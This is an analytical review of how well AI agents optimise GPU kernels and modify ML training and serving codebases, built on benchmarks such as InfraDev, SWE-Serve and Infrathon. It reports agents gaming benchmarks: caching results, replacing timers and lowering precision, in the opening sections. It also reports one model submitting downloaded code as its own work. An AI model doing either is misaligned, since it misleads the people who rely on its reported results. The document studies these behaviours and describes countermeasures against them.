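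Agents that can read the evaluation code have found other ways to cheat. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports early speed-ups of more than a thousandfold on one kernel. The timing program reused the same inputs, so the agent had its kernel store the first answer and return it on every later run. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agent's submissions for reward hacking. Some ran work where the timer didn't record it, some replaced the timing functions, and others used less precise arithmetic than the task required.

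Evaluators have responded by leaving agents less to exploit. Luo and colleagues let their agents edit only the kernel and keep the tests, data and timing code fixed. Lin and colleagues run every submission in a separate process, give each timed run fresh copies of its inputs, and check that the timer is unaltered. They test correctness several times on random data. They also use a language model to check the code for suspicious patterns, and a person reviews any solution that might become a new baseline.

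To stop agents from hiding work, Lin and colleagues ban a standard technique for running several streams of operations at once, even though honest engineers also use it. They still expect new exploits. Readers of published results are safest distrusting any very large speed-up until somebody has tested the code on inputs and timers that the agent never saw.

Even a kernel that gets its speedup legitimately can do badly in a full model. Zeng and colleagues describe an image-processing layer that an agent made much faster in isolation but that slowed the whole model down. In the isolated test, the layer had to fetch its inputs from main memory, which the new kernel did well. In the real model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the chip's fast memory and the advantage disappeared. Another kernel read past the end of its data. In isolation it happened to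 land on valid memory and passed, but the same mistake can crash a full model.

Their solution is to accept a kernel only if it makes the complete model faster. Measured on complete models, with ordinary PyTorch again as the baseline, their system sped up all ten language models they tried, by a geometric mean of 3.9 times on A100 chips and 7.0 times on the newer H100. The speedups varied widely between models. On the H100, Llama-2-13B, a conventional language model, ran 1.9 times as fast, and a small model with the less common Mamba design ran 33 times as fast. The agent's attention kernels were competitive with experts' kernels at some input sizes and slower at others.

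Speedups may also come from code outside the kernel. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that wrote attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips, to replace the ones vLLM uses. Several of its decisive gains came from the surrounding code, where, for instance, one unnecessary copy of data took about 38 microseconds on every call. The finished code for Blackwell chips is 10,200 lines long, and somebody would have to maintain it.

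### Production code at Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI have both reported gains on code they already ran at large scale, where engineers had good financial reasons to remove obvious waste.

Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It keeps a collection of scored programs, and fixed rules pick promising ones for a language model to modify. Google said AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training its Gemini models by 23% on average, compared with a method its experts had designed, and had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The reduction in training time was much smaller because this kernel accounts for only about a twentieth of it. In AlphaEvolve, the model writes each candidate without being able to test it first. Chen and colleagues instead gave the model control of the whole search, and report results about 31% better than the strongest of three earlier evolutionary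 systems, one of which was an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels", and that its work on kernels cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%. If cost is proportional to the hardware in use, the same chips can now handle a quarter more work. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, a related language, and it uses a tool called FpSan to help check that the new kernels calculate correctly.

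Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens that fit its own predictions, so it can produce several in the time it would normally take to produce one. Better drafts save more time. According to OpenAI, Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model, started the training, and dealt with hardware failures and instability. The new draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

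This is the clearest reported case of a model making itself cheaper to run, but the account is OpenAI's own, on a page that promotes the model's low price. OpenAI doesn't publish the old kernels, the timings or how much engineers helped, and it attributes the 20% to several kinds of kernel work combined. The claims are plausible given what Chen and colleagues found with a weaker model, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed them.

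### A training program that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Clark gives the scores for four models and notes that the code runs only on CPUs. The last column of the table shows how long a one-hour run would take after Claude's changes.

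| Who optimised the code | Date | Average speed-up | One-hour run now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× | 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× | 2 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 69 seconds |
| A skilled person, in 4 to 8 hours | n/a | 4× | 15 minutes |

In less than a year, Claude went from somewhat worse than a skilled person to thirteen times better by this measure. Anthropic concludes that Claude is now "superhuman" at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment.

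Anthropic warns against reading much into the 52-fold speed-up. The multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so it does not show how much faster real training would be. If the starting code had been twice as fast, the same final program would have scored 26. Anthropic considers the comparisons between models, and between models and people, more informative because every model and person starts from the same code.

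Four to eight hours is a short time to optimise unfamiliar code, and Anthropic doesn't say what an expert would achieve in a month. The result shows that Claude is far ahead of a good researcher who has one working day. That matters to a laboratory, where most experimental code never gets more attention than this. But it is weak evidence of how Claude would compare with a team that has already tuned the same code for years.

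Two public projects come closer to that second comparison. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the change if the model predicts text better, and repeats. Because the training time is fixed, the agent can improve how the model learns as well as how fast the code runs. Karpathy reported that over about two days the agent tried around 700 changes to nanochat, a training project he had already tuned by hand. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match the older model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This 11% gain is much smaller than the factor of 52, but the agent started from much better code.

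In the NanoGPT speed-run, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100 GPUs in the shortest time. They cut the record from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than three minutes in 2025, a more than fifteenfold improvement that came partly from new training methods. So human experts can also speed up training many times over when they have a slow starting point and many months. In 2025, researchers at Meta tested whether agents could get from one record to the next, but the agents struggled even with detailed hints about what people had done. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to current ones. A useful test now would be whether agents can keep setting records in an open contest against human experts.

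### Ahead of experts, or ahead of slow code

A contest at the MLSys conference in 2026 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Entrants had to write kernels for Nvidia's B200, and the organisers compared them with FlashInfer, a library of kernels for serving language models. Luo and colleagues worked on three of the tasks with a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6. One planned, several wrote code, and others profiled the results or searched for references. They measured the kernels on their own B200 against plain PyTorch code and against FlashInfer:

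| Task | FlashInfer over PyTorch | Agents over PyTorch | Agents over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 52× | 1,101× | 21× |
| Sparse attention | 10× | 181× | 18× |
| Mixture of experts | 47× | 93× | 2.0× |

Sparse attention saves work by considering only the most relevant tokens, here up to 2,048 of them. The thousandfold speed-up in choosing them is real but easy to misread, because in 69 of the 128 test inputs no sequence had more than 2,048 tokens, so the right answer was to choose all of them. The agents' kernel checked for this and skipped the calculation, which the PyTorch code carried out anyway. On longer inputs the speed-up was still enormous, at between 107 and 756 times. But a library that can be made 18 or 21 times faster has probably not had much tuning for these tasks.

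The last row is the best guide to how agents compare with experts, because it covers mixture-of-experts models, whose kernels have had more attention. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. In the contest's official measurement, the agents' kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, compared with 1.68 for the top entry in the track for agents with human assistance. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports 1.62 for the same task, and Chen and colleagues reached 1.60 in one day. These similar results suggest that the kernels are approaching a common limit. On long inputs, the matrix multiplications in Luo and colleagues' kernel already kept the chip's processors at least 95% busy.

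Luo and colleagues never edited the kernels, but they did step in when the search stalled. Their agents tended to keep making small adjustments after progress had stopped, abandoned good ideas because of unrelated bugs, and didn't look hard enough for published examples. Fixing these problems usually took a manager's judgement and only limited knowledge of CUDA. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, also report that agents wrote every line of their entries, which won awards in three categories in a field of 245 submissions.

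Agents therefore outperform experts on at least some individual kernels. The gains over cuDNN and FlashInfer are the best evidence for this, because the researchers named the expert code and measured both versions on the same chip. Google's and OpenAI's reports also support it, but we have only the companies' word for them. Autoresearch improved on one expert's tuning of his own project. The speed-ups of dozens or thousands of times, including Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up and everything measured against plain PyTorch, show only that agents can write much faster code than an unoptimised version, or than a person can produce with a few hours to improve it.

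Nobody has yet shown that agents can do this work as cheaply as engineers. The mixture-of-experts kernel from Luo and colleagues took about a billion tokens, and they don't compare the cost of those tokens with an engineer's salary. Shen and colleagues, who surveyed AI's use across all this infrastructure, don't take the results so far as evidence that language models alone can replace its specialists.

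Beating unoptimised code is still very useful, because most AI code is not highly optimised. Lin and colleagues found 7,400 distinct pieces of computation in the 124 models they examined, and new designs add more. FlashAttention appeared five years after the transformer models it was built for, and Ouyang and colleagues note that adapting it to Nvidia's Hopper chips took another two years. Experts can give that much attention to only a few kernels, but an agent that needs a day or a week for each can work on the rest.

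## Changing whole training and serving codebases

Unlike a new kernel, most changes to a training framework or serving engine involve many files, and some of them work only when several GPUs run together. In 2026 several groups tested agents on such changes, mostly by asking them to reproduce changes that engineers had already made. The best agents completed from a tenth to almost nine tenths of the tasks, depending on the project, the size of the changes and what the tests checked.

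### Redoing 36 merged changes

Deng and colleagues built InfraDev from 36 pull requests that maintainers had merged into Megatron-LM (19), vLLM (10) and verl (7). They started with all 21,389 pull requests merged into these projects between January 2025 and September 2026, kept those that added tests and changed at least 1,000 lines, and picked by hand the ones that affect core functions. The changes average 1,818 lines across 17.4 files, and 20 need more than one GPU to run. Nineteen add a feature and 15 save time, memory or communication.

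The agent receives the repository as it was just before the change, along with a written description. It has 2.5 hours on a machine with eight GPUs and never sees the tests used to grade its work.

Grading starts with the tests that came with the original pull request, as in SWE-bench. These are weak here. In 24 of the 36 tasks, none of them checks a numerical result. Deng and colleagues therefore added hidden probes, which are tests for requirements that the official tests miss. A separate agent writes them:

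1. It summarises what the pull request promises to do.
2. It writes deliberately wrong patches that pass every official test but break one of those promises.
3. It writes probes for the promises. For a change that moves intermediate results out of GPU memory, for example, the probe measures how many bytes actually move.
4. It checks that every probe passes three times in a row on the engineers' own patch. Every probe must also fail on the old code, on each wrong patch, and on a hollow patch whose new functions exist but raise an error when called.
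5. It revises the probes and the wrong patches until they meet these conditions.

Another agent then rewrites the description so that it gives every behaviour the tests check and every function name they call, without explaining how to do the work. A task counts as solved only if the agent's patch passes at least as many tests as the engineers' patch. Six models attempted each task once:

| Model | Megatron-LM (19) | verl (7) | vLLM (10) | All 36 | All 36, official tests only |
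|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 (38.9%) | 21 |
| HY4 preview | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 (36.1%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 (30.6%) | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 (30.6%) | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 (30.6%) | 16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 (25.0%) | 14 |

Across all six models, 102 patches passed every official test, and the hidden probes rejected 33 of them. The probes had the largest effect on verl, where GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on all seven tasks but solved only three. They had little effect on vLLM, where the official tests alone rejected eight or nine of every ten patches, so the probes do not explain the low score on serving code.

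Failed patches often passed most of their tests. The models' average pass rates ranged from 74% to 83% of the tests on a task, and even on vLLM they ranged from 61% to 72%. But a patch that passes three quarters of its tests may still crash the engine, so the share of tasks solved is more useful.

Scores of this kind depend heavily on how the task is worded. With the original pull-request descriptions instead of the rewritten ones, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks. This is weak evidence about their skill, because the tests call functions by names that an agent cannot guess.

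### How the patches fail

Deng and colleagues sorted 1,754 failed tests, from all the models except GPT-6 Sol, into three main classes of error.

Structural errors, in which the new code doesn't fit the program around it, affected 48% of the patches. In a simple case, a patch changes the inputs a function expects while another file still calls it in the old way. Errors in stored data are harder to catch. A cache can return the right answer on the first call but store something that makes the second call wrong, and the official tests usually check only a single call. Of the 35 patches with stored-data errors, 15 failed only on the hidden probes.

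Code with a numerical error runs but produces wrong values. One Megatron-LM patch computed a loss of 19.95 when the correct value was exactly zero. All 24 patches with numerical errors used a wrong algorithm, and none failed only because of lost precision. This surprised Deng and colleagues, who find in their own work as infrastructure engineers that the algorithm is easy and matching the precision is hard.

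Behavioural errors leave the values right but miss something else the task required. Many involve CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it, so that the CPU doesn't have to launch each operation again. The Python code around those operations doesn't run during a replay. A patch that updates a counter in Python at every step therefore works with CUDA graphs off, but when they are on, the counter stops changing after the graph is recorded. On the four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60% of the patches had an error that appeared only under a particular condition, compared with 15% on the other tasks.

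These error classes help explain why vLLM was so difficult. About three quarters of the vLLM patches had a structural error, compared with about a third of the Megatron-LM patches. More than half of the vLLM patches had a behavioural error.

Agents also rarely tested for what they had been asked to achieve, whereas an engineer asked to reduce memory use would normally measure it first. The agents wrote their own tests in 94 of the 103 runs that Deng and colleagues traced, but fewer than 2% of the checks in those tests measured memory, time or traffic. In 11 of the traced runs, the patch failed to save what it should have, and the agent had checked for any such saving in only one of these.

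Some of this may be habit, which instructions can change. Deng and colleagues wrote a short guide that tells the agent to find every caller of a function it alters, compare each new calculation with a plain PyTorch version, measure the promised saving, and test with CUDA graphs on. GPT-5.6 Sol solved ten of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks (52.6%) with the guide and eight (42.1%) without it, in one run each. The guide contains no answers, but its advice comes from failures on these same tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol's own, so the gain on unfamiliar work could be smaller.

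### Finding the bottleneck is the easier half

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that fail at performance work because they look in the wrong place from agents that find the right place but can't write a working improvement. It uses 54 changes by engineers that had made vLLM or SGLang faster. For each one, agents got the earlier code, a description of the slow part, and two hours to work. An agent succeeded if it worked on the same part of the code as the engineers and came within 5% of their speed or beat it. A language model judged whether it had worked on the same part.

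| Harness and model | vLLM: right place | vLLM: success | SGLang: right place | SGLang: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 of 39 | 18 | 12 of 15 | 4 |
| TRAE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 of 39 | 11 | 15 of 15 | 12 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 28 of 39 | 8 | 15 of 15 | 12 |
| TRAE, GPT-5 | 34 of 39 | 7 | 15 of 15 | 13 |

On vLLM, TRAE with GPT-5 found the right place most often but succeeded least often. On SGLang the order reversed. The agents in the first two rows use the same model in different harnesses, yet one succeeded three times as often as the other on SGLang. A model's result on one codebase with one harness is therefore a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere, though with only 15 SGLang tasks, some of the reversal could be chance.

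Nangia and colleagues also found speed-ups that would have passed a test of speed alone. One patch matched the engineers' speed on a model called Bamba-9B, but the agent had hard-coded some tensor sizes, and the model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 32% to zero.

These models are from 2025, so the success rates are out of date. The tasks were also small, because the researchers left out any change that touched ten files or more. Nobody checked the language model's judgements against a person's.

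### Why 36.53% is not a percentage of human skill

*Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 85 tasks from real training and serving code. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 36.53%. Because of how the benchmark is scored, this does not mean the model can do roughly a third of what an engineer can.

Some tasks ask for a feature and score 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The others ask for speed, and their score depends on a reference solution, which in many cases is the code the engineers themselves wrote. If the agent's version runs s times as fast as the starting code and the reference runs s_ref times as fast, the reward is

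R = 0 if s ≤ s_ref, and otherwise R = min(1, ln(s / s_ref) / ln(s_ref))

Suppose the engineers made the code 1.5 times as fast and the agent makes it 1.8 times as fast. The agent is ahead by a factor of 1.2, so its reward is ln(1.2) / ln(1.5), or about 0.45. Full marks require a speed-up of 2.25, which is 1.5 squared. On any performance task, an agent that only matches the engineers' speed-up scores zero.

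The formula also gives the same lead a different score depending on the reference's speed-up. Running 10% faster than the reference earns full marks if the reference's speed-up was 1.1x, but only about 0.09 if it was 3x.

The tasks come in three formats:

| Format | Tasks | What the agent may change | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or speed up a kernel | 55 | one file | 37.16 | 26.09 | 25.46 |
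| Build or improve a feature | 20 | several files in a part of the repository | 21.60 | 19.55 | 13.98 |
| Speed up a whole system | 10 | anything in the repository | 62.94 | 56.41 | 40.33 |

Ding and colleagues stress that every model did worse on repository-level features than on kernels, which fits the structural errors in InfraDev. But in the last row, Opus 5's rewards on the ten whole-system tasks add up to about 6.3. No task can contribute more than 1, so Opus 5 must have earned a reward on at least seven. If all ten were performance tasks, as the format suggests, it beat the reference on most of them. On a task where the reference achieved a speed-up of 1.5, a reward of 0.63 would mean a speed-up of 1.94.

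The comparison between rows isn't quite fair, however. Agents could submit a kernel only once, but on performance tasks in the other two formats they could submit up to 16 times, with feedback after each submission, and only the best one counted.

Ding and colleagues compared Opus 5 with weaker models on one of the whole-system tasks. Opus 5 built small local versions of the test so that it could reject bad ideas without running the full test. When one of its changes seemed to slow training down, it found that the edit had invalidated a cache of compiled code, so the run had spent time recompiling. It repeated the comparison with the cache in the same state both times, saw almost no difference in speed, and kept the change, which made the trained model slightly better. Weaker models more often credited or blamed their most recent edit. This is only one task, but identifying causes correctly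 matters in all performance work, because timings are noisy and one change can affect another.

### One serving task in ten, or three in four

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of InfraDev is Nvidia's *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 53 tasks made from changes that SGLang's maintainers had merged since December 2025. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 75% of the tasks on average over three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that solved only one of ten vLLM tasks in InfraDev.

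Both benchmarks involve serving engines that do much the same job, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Every InfraDev change is at least 1,000 lines long, whereas the median SWE-Serve change is 553 lines across seven files, and the smallest is 11 lines. SWE-Serve tasks also need at most one GPU, so they don't include coordinating several.

Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers checked their tests. Williams and colleagues admitted only 53 of 156 candidate tasks, and they looked for correct solutions that their tests would reject. The conditions listed above for InfraDev's probes include no such search. A probe must accept the engineers' patch and reject wrong ones, but it might still reject a different patch that is equally good. OpenAI found this fault in many SWE-bench Verified problems that models kept failing. Some of InfraDev's failures could therefore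 be errors in the tests, although the ones that Deng and colleagues describe, such as a loss of 19.95 instead of zero, are clearly real.

Even in SWE-Serve, agents often wrote code whose parts worked separately but not together. For 19 of the tasks, the tests include starting a live server with a real model and sending it requests. Of 627 patches for these tasks, 69.4% passed all the other tests, but only 45.9% passed the live tests as well. So about a third of the patches that passed the other tests failed the live ones, almost the same share as in InfraDev. One task was to add support for Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model from Google. Sixteen of the 33 patches for it passed all the other tests but failed to serve the model correctly.

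Removing any set of tests makes passing easier, so Williams and colleagues ran a control on 12 tasks, removing an equal number of ordinary tests instead. Removing the live tests let through twice as many failed patches as removing the ordinary ones, but the difference in pass rates was only 2.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.3). Live tests probably catch more errors than ordinary ones, but the control is not conclusive.

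Agents also did worse when a task involved several parts of the engine. The average pass rate was 69.0% on tasks whose tests covered one area, such as scheduling or memory, and 47.7% on tasks whose tests covered more. Among the tasks that ran on a GPU, the rate was 29 percentage points lower where the tests checked requests that overlap in time, though there were only six such tasks. It was 21 points lower where data had to survive from one operation to the next, which matches the errors in stored data that Deng and colleagues found.

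Williams and colleagues blocked access to the public web because, in an earlier trial with web access, all three models they tested had looked up the original changes. The same problem could affect the other benchmarks. ISO-Bench allowed network access, and InfraDev's prompt tells agents not to look up the pull request. Models may also have seen some of the changes in training, as with SWE-bench. Both problems would raise the agents' scores.

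### Moving a codebase to another framework

Sometimes a team has to rewrite a whole repository for a different framework, for example to use Google's AI chips, which work best with JAX. The team has to restructure the code as well as translate it, because a PyTorch model is a set of objects that hold their own parameters and change them in place, while JAX is designed for functions that take the parameters as input and return new ones, with no hidden state.

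Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *T2J-BENCH*, gave agents 63 such migrations, 45 of them training programs and 18 serving engines. The agents had three hours for each. A separate program then ran the result with PyTorch removed from the machine, so that an agent couldn't get the right answers by quietly calling the old code. The score is

R = structure × (numbers + behaviour) / 2

Here "structure" is the share of checks the new repository passes on its interfaces and its independence from PyTorch. "Numbers" measures how closely single calculations match the original, and "behaviour" measures how closely whole training or serving runs match it. A repository that passes 90% of the structural checks and scores 0.7 and 0.8 on the other two, an average of 0.75, gets 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675.

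Claude Opus 5 in the OpenCode harness scored highest of 20 off-the-shelf combinations of model and harness, averaging 0.676 over three runs. The researchers' own migrations scored 0.980. The score gives credit for partial agreement, so 0.676 does not mean the agent completed two thirds of the migrations. The agent scored above 0.8 on two of the three kinds of training but only 0.597 on the third, a reinforcement-learning method called PPO. Its lowest score, 0.344, was on serving engines that process a batch of requests of different lengths. When Opus 5 ran in Claude Code instead, the migrated code generated different text from the original or stored different data in the key-value cache in about 30 of the 63 migrations, and arranged the model's parameters wrongly in about 29.

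Extra time did not reliably help. When Feng and colleagues told the agent in OpenCode to keep working on its finished migrations, 22 of the 63 got worse and the average score fell from 0.676 to 0.628, then to about 0.60 after a second continuation. They then built a harness that repeatedly runs the original program beside the new one and reports where they differ. With this feedback, only two migrations got worse in the second round, and the best configuration reached 0.723.

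A Google team had already used the original program as a guide in this way. Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* that their system matched the original numbers on 91% of 11 small neural-network modules, compared with 9% for plain prompting. They also tried it on ten full repositories, where human evaluators could make one or two small edits to guide the agent. Four of the migrations matched the original completely, while DETR, an object-detection model from Facebook, reached only 57%. Both projects suggest that agents do much better when they can compare their work with something known to be right, which an engineer adding a new feature to vLLM seldom has.

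### A day instead of two hours

The time limits in these tests are short for changes of this size, and newer models have appeared since. In November, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Infrathon* by giving six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours for each of 11 kernel-level tasks and 24 hours for each of 14 larger ones. Earlier benchmarks of whole systems were shorter or narrower. They include InferenceBench (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026), in which an agent has to speed up a complete inference service.

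In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best result in the second half of its time. The median late gain was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. When Hu and colleagues split the computing time for a whole system into four independent attempts, the best one reached only 77% of the score from a single long run. On single kernels, the short attempts did as well as the long run. GPT-6 Astra led after a quarter of the time and Opus 5.5 led from halfway on, so the ranking of models depends on when the test stops.

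In the benchmark's best result, Opus 5.5 improved on Quant-VideoGen, a method human researchers designed to compress the large key-value cache kept by video-generating models. Quant-VideoGen groups similar entries, subtracts what each group has in common, and rounds the remaining differences one value at a time. Opus 5.5 kept the grouping but, before rounding, used patterns across the remaining differences to describe them with fewer numbers. After rounding, it gave the most common values the shortest codes. In tests on two video models, compression rose from an average of 6.8 times to 19.9 times, and the pictures were closer to those generated without compression than Quant-VideoGen's were.

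Earlier in the same run, Opus 5.5 downloaded the researchers' codec weights from the internet and submitted them as its own work. A checking program, which uses another language model to compare each submission with the instructions, rejected the submission.

The agents also wasted time through carelessness. One compared 20 versions of a kernel before noticing that every trial had run the same stored copy. Others declared their work finished too early. GLM 5.3 Flash did this on an attention kernel, then made the kernel another 25% faster after an automatic prompt to continue.

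Longer limits clearly help when an agent can measure its progress and keep improving, but they may help less on tasks like those in InfraDev. GPT-6 Sol used an average of only 44 of its 150 minutes per task, so it mostly stopped early, treating the work as finished. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged about 136 minutes and probably ran out of time on some tasks. In SWE-Serve, where the limits were 210 minutes or 350 steps, only 2.4% of attempts failed because they reached a limit.

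### How far the results support "not yet"

Deng and colleagues conclude that coding agents cannot yet develop real AI infrastructure, but their data support a narrower version of that claim.

The sample is small. GPT-6 Sol, at 38.9%, completed only three more tasks than each of three other models at 30.6%, and with one run per task, a repeat could easily change the order. If the 36 tasks are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Sol is about 25% to 55%. For one success in ten on vLLM, it is about 2% to 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers noticed signs that the service was running a degraded version of it that week. The ranking therefore means little, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why six models all failed on most of the tasks.

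The more serious gap is that nobody gave human engineers the same tasks under the same limits. The engineers' patches count as solutions by definition, because the researchers used them to set the standard for a solved task. The people who wrote those patches already knew the project, could ask colleagues, and could fix whatever reviewers found. We don't know how long they took. To produce an average InfraDev change in 2.5 hours, an engineer would need to write or edit 12 lines a minute without a break, which few people could do at all, let alone correctly. GPT-6 Sol, at an average cost of $5.37 per task, may already be well ahead of a skilled person given the same amount of time, but it is well behind a project's usual process of writing, testing and review.

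ISO-Bench and Φ-Bench compare agents with engineers' code, but neither controls for how long the engineers spent on it. A matched test would give the rewritten descriptions to two groups, experienced maintainers and good engineers new to the project, with the same hours and hidden tests. It would be expensive, since one task could occupy a specialist for days. Without it, these benchmarks can show how often agents succeed, but not whether people would succeed more often.

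Most of these benchmarks also left out the newest models. InfraDev included neither GPT-6 Astra nor any Claude model, and SWE-Serve, Φ-Bench and T2J-Bench all stopped at Opus 5. Hu and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and Astra on Infrathon, where the two had the best final results on 23 of 25 tasks. But Infrathon measures how far an agent can improve something, so its scores can't be converted into a share of tasks solved. The newest models would probably score above 38.9% on InfraDev, but nobody has published their results.

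For a team that uses these agents today, the number of faulty patches that pass the tests may be the more useful figure. GPT-6 Sol passed the official tests on 21 of the 36 tasks, but the hidden probes found faults in seven of those patches. A project that merged whatever passed its own tests would have merged those seven too.

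## Maintaining PyTorch, vLLM and other shared projects

A benchmark grades an agent's patch once, at submission, but a project's maintainers may have to maintain that patch for years. Agents now write many of the pull requests to projects such as PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers, but people still decide which ones to accept.

### What maintainers want besides a correct patch

The most basic requirement is compatibility with users' existing programs and many kinds of hardware. vLLM supports more than 1,000 model designs and 600 types of AI chip. According to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), a change that works on Nvidia's H100 may fail to compile for AMD's chips, run slowly on the newer B200, or slightly alter a model's output on one kind of hardware.

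Results also have to be reproducible, which takes judgement because different chips round numbers differently. According to the JAX contributors' guide, numerical tests often need different tolerances on TPUs, Google's AI chips, than on ordinary processors. When a test fails by a small margin, somebody has to decide whether the cause is harmless rounding or a bug, because loosening the tolerance would make the test pass in either case.

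Updates to outside software can also change the test results. Luu describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday, although nothing relevant in vLLM had changed. FlashInfer, the kernel library, had released a new version, and vLLM's build had installed it automatically. vLLM's tests now use a fixed version of every outside package, and the team updates those versions from time to time.

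Good design makes the next change easier, and agents often neglect it. Transformers is a large library of model implementations, many of which work in similar ways. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* warns that agents tend to look at the code too narrowly and fix one model in a way that makes it diverge from the others. It also warns that they add workarounds instead of finding the cause of a bug, and believe users who have misdiagnosed their own problem. Such fixes may pass their tests but make the library a little harder to maintain.

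Finally, somebody has to take responsibility for the change when it causes problems later. Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer, argues on ezyang's blog that a senior engineer works out what a project needs without being asked, whereas a helpful assistant's first duty is to follow instructions. Benchmarks rarely test the ability to work out what a project needs, because their designers have already chosen the task.

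### Testing 64 changes a day

vLLM's maintainers merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, or 64 a day. The project ran 13 million minutes of test jobs that month, about 113 hours per merged commit. Luu doesn't say how many of the commits came from agents.

When a pull request looks ready to merge, an automated system picks the tests relevant to the change from a set of 266 jobs. An edit to the documentation might need a few jobs, while a change to important kernels can start more than a hundred on different kinds of hardware. The tests take one to two hours on average.

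In May 2026, this system let two serious faults through. Version 0.20.0 of vLLM broke gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, when users split it across several Blackwell GPUs. It also made DeepSeek V4 much slower on Nvidia's GB200. The team had to release two emergency patches within days. No test had run these models end to end on that hardware, so the test results showed neither fault.

The team responded by adding a second layer of tests. Every night, it now tests 17 combinations of model and hardware for speed, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning, and the ability to call outside tools correctly. Maintainers publish a new version every two weeks, but they delay the release if no candidate passes all the ordinary, speed and accuracy tests.

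An AI bot compares each night's test results with the previous night's, reads the error logs, and searches recent commits for the one that caused a failure. It then prepares a pull request to undo that commit, for a maintainer to accept or reject. The bot proposes about 1.5 reversals a day and correctly identifies both the failure and the commit around 70% of the time. This gives the engineer on duty a head start, but accepting every proposal would regularly undo the wrong commits.

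Better tests also make it safer to accept code from agents, since they catch some of the slowdowns and wrong answers that were missed in May. But 17 combinations are a tiny fraction of what vLLM supports, and Luu acknowledges that the team can't say whether its tests exercise every part of the code. Maintainers have to use their judgement for what the tests don't cover.

### PyTorch's playbook

Within about a year, PyTorch's developers went from distrusting AI-written code to merging it. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025), Yang recalls that early in 2025 such code was too sloppy for a production codebase. By the time he wrote the post, he was submitting and reviewing PyTorch pull requests that relied heavily on language models.

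Yang (2026), in *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026*, writes that AI is the author of "many" of the project's pull requests, but gives no percentage. The playbook partly describes what some of the team already do and partly proposes rules for everyone else. How closely people must read the code depends on how it was made and where it will go:

| Kind of work | Who reads the code | Conditions |
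|---|---|---|
| AI writes what a person would otherwise have typed | The author reads every line, and another person reviews it | The author answers for every line |
| Agents produce many small fixes in parallel | The person running the agents reviews first, then the project's reviewers | The team agrees beforehand that the fixes are worth the reviewing time |
| AI writes a whole component that nobody reads line by line | An owner reviews the design, and an AI reviewer checks the code | The component stays outside PyTorch's main repository, behind an interface that a person designed |

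Yang mentions "obvious growing pains" without listing them, though several of his rules suggest what they were. He wants authors to tell reviewers in what order to read a large change, and to keep cosmetic edits separate from edits that change what the program does. If an agent fixes a problem a reviewer raised, the author has to check that the fix was actually made. Authors should also answer reviewers' questions themselves rather than pass them to an agent. These rules save reviewers time, which Yang considers the main bottleneck now that code takes little effort to produce.

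Code that nobody has read still needs an owner who understands its design, and the team must be able to throw it all away and rewrite it properly. It can't be part of a public interface whose behaviour users depend on. Yang prefers cases where a separate program can verify the output, because bugs in the unread code then matter less.

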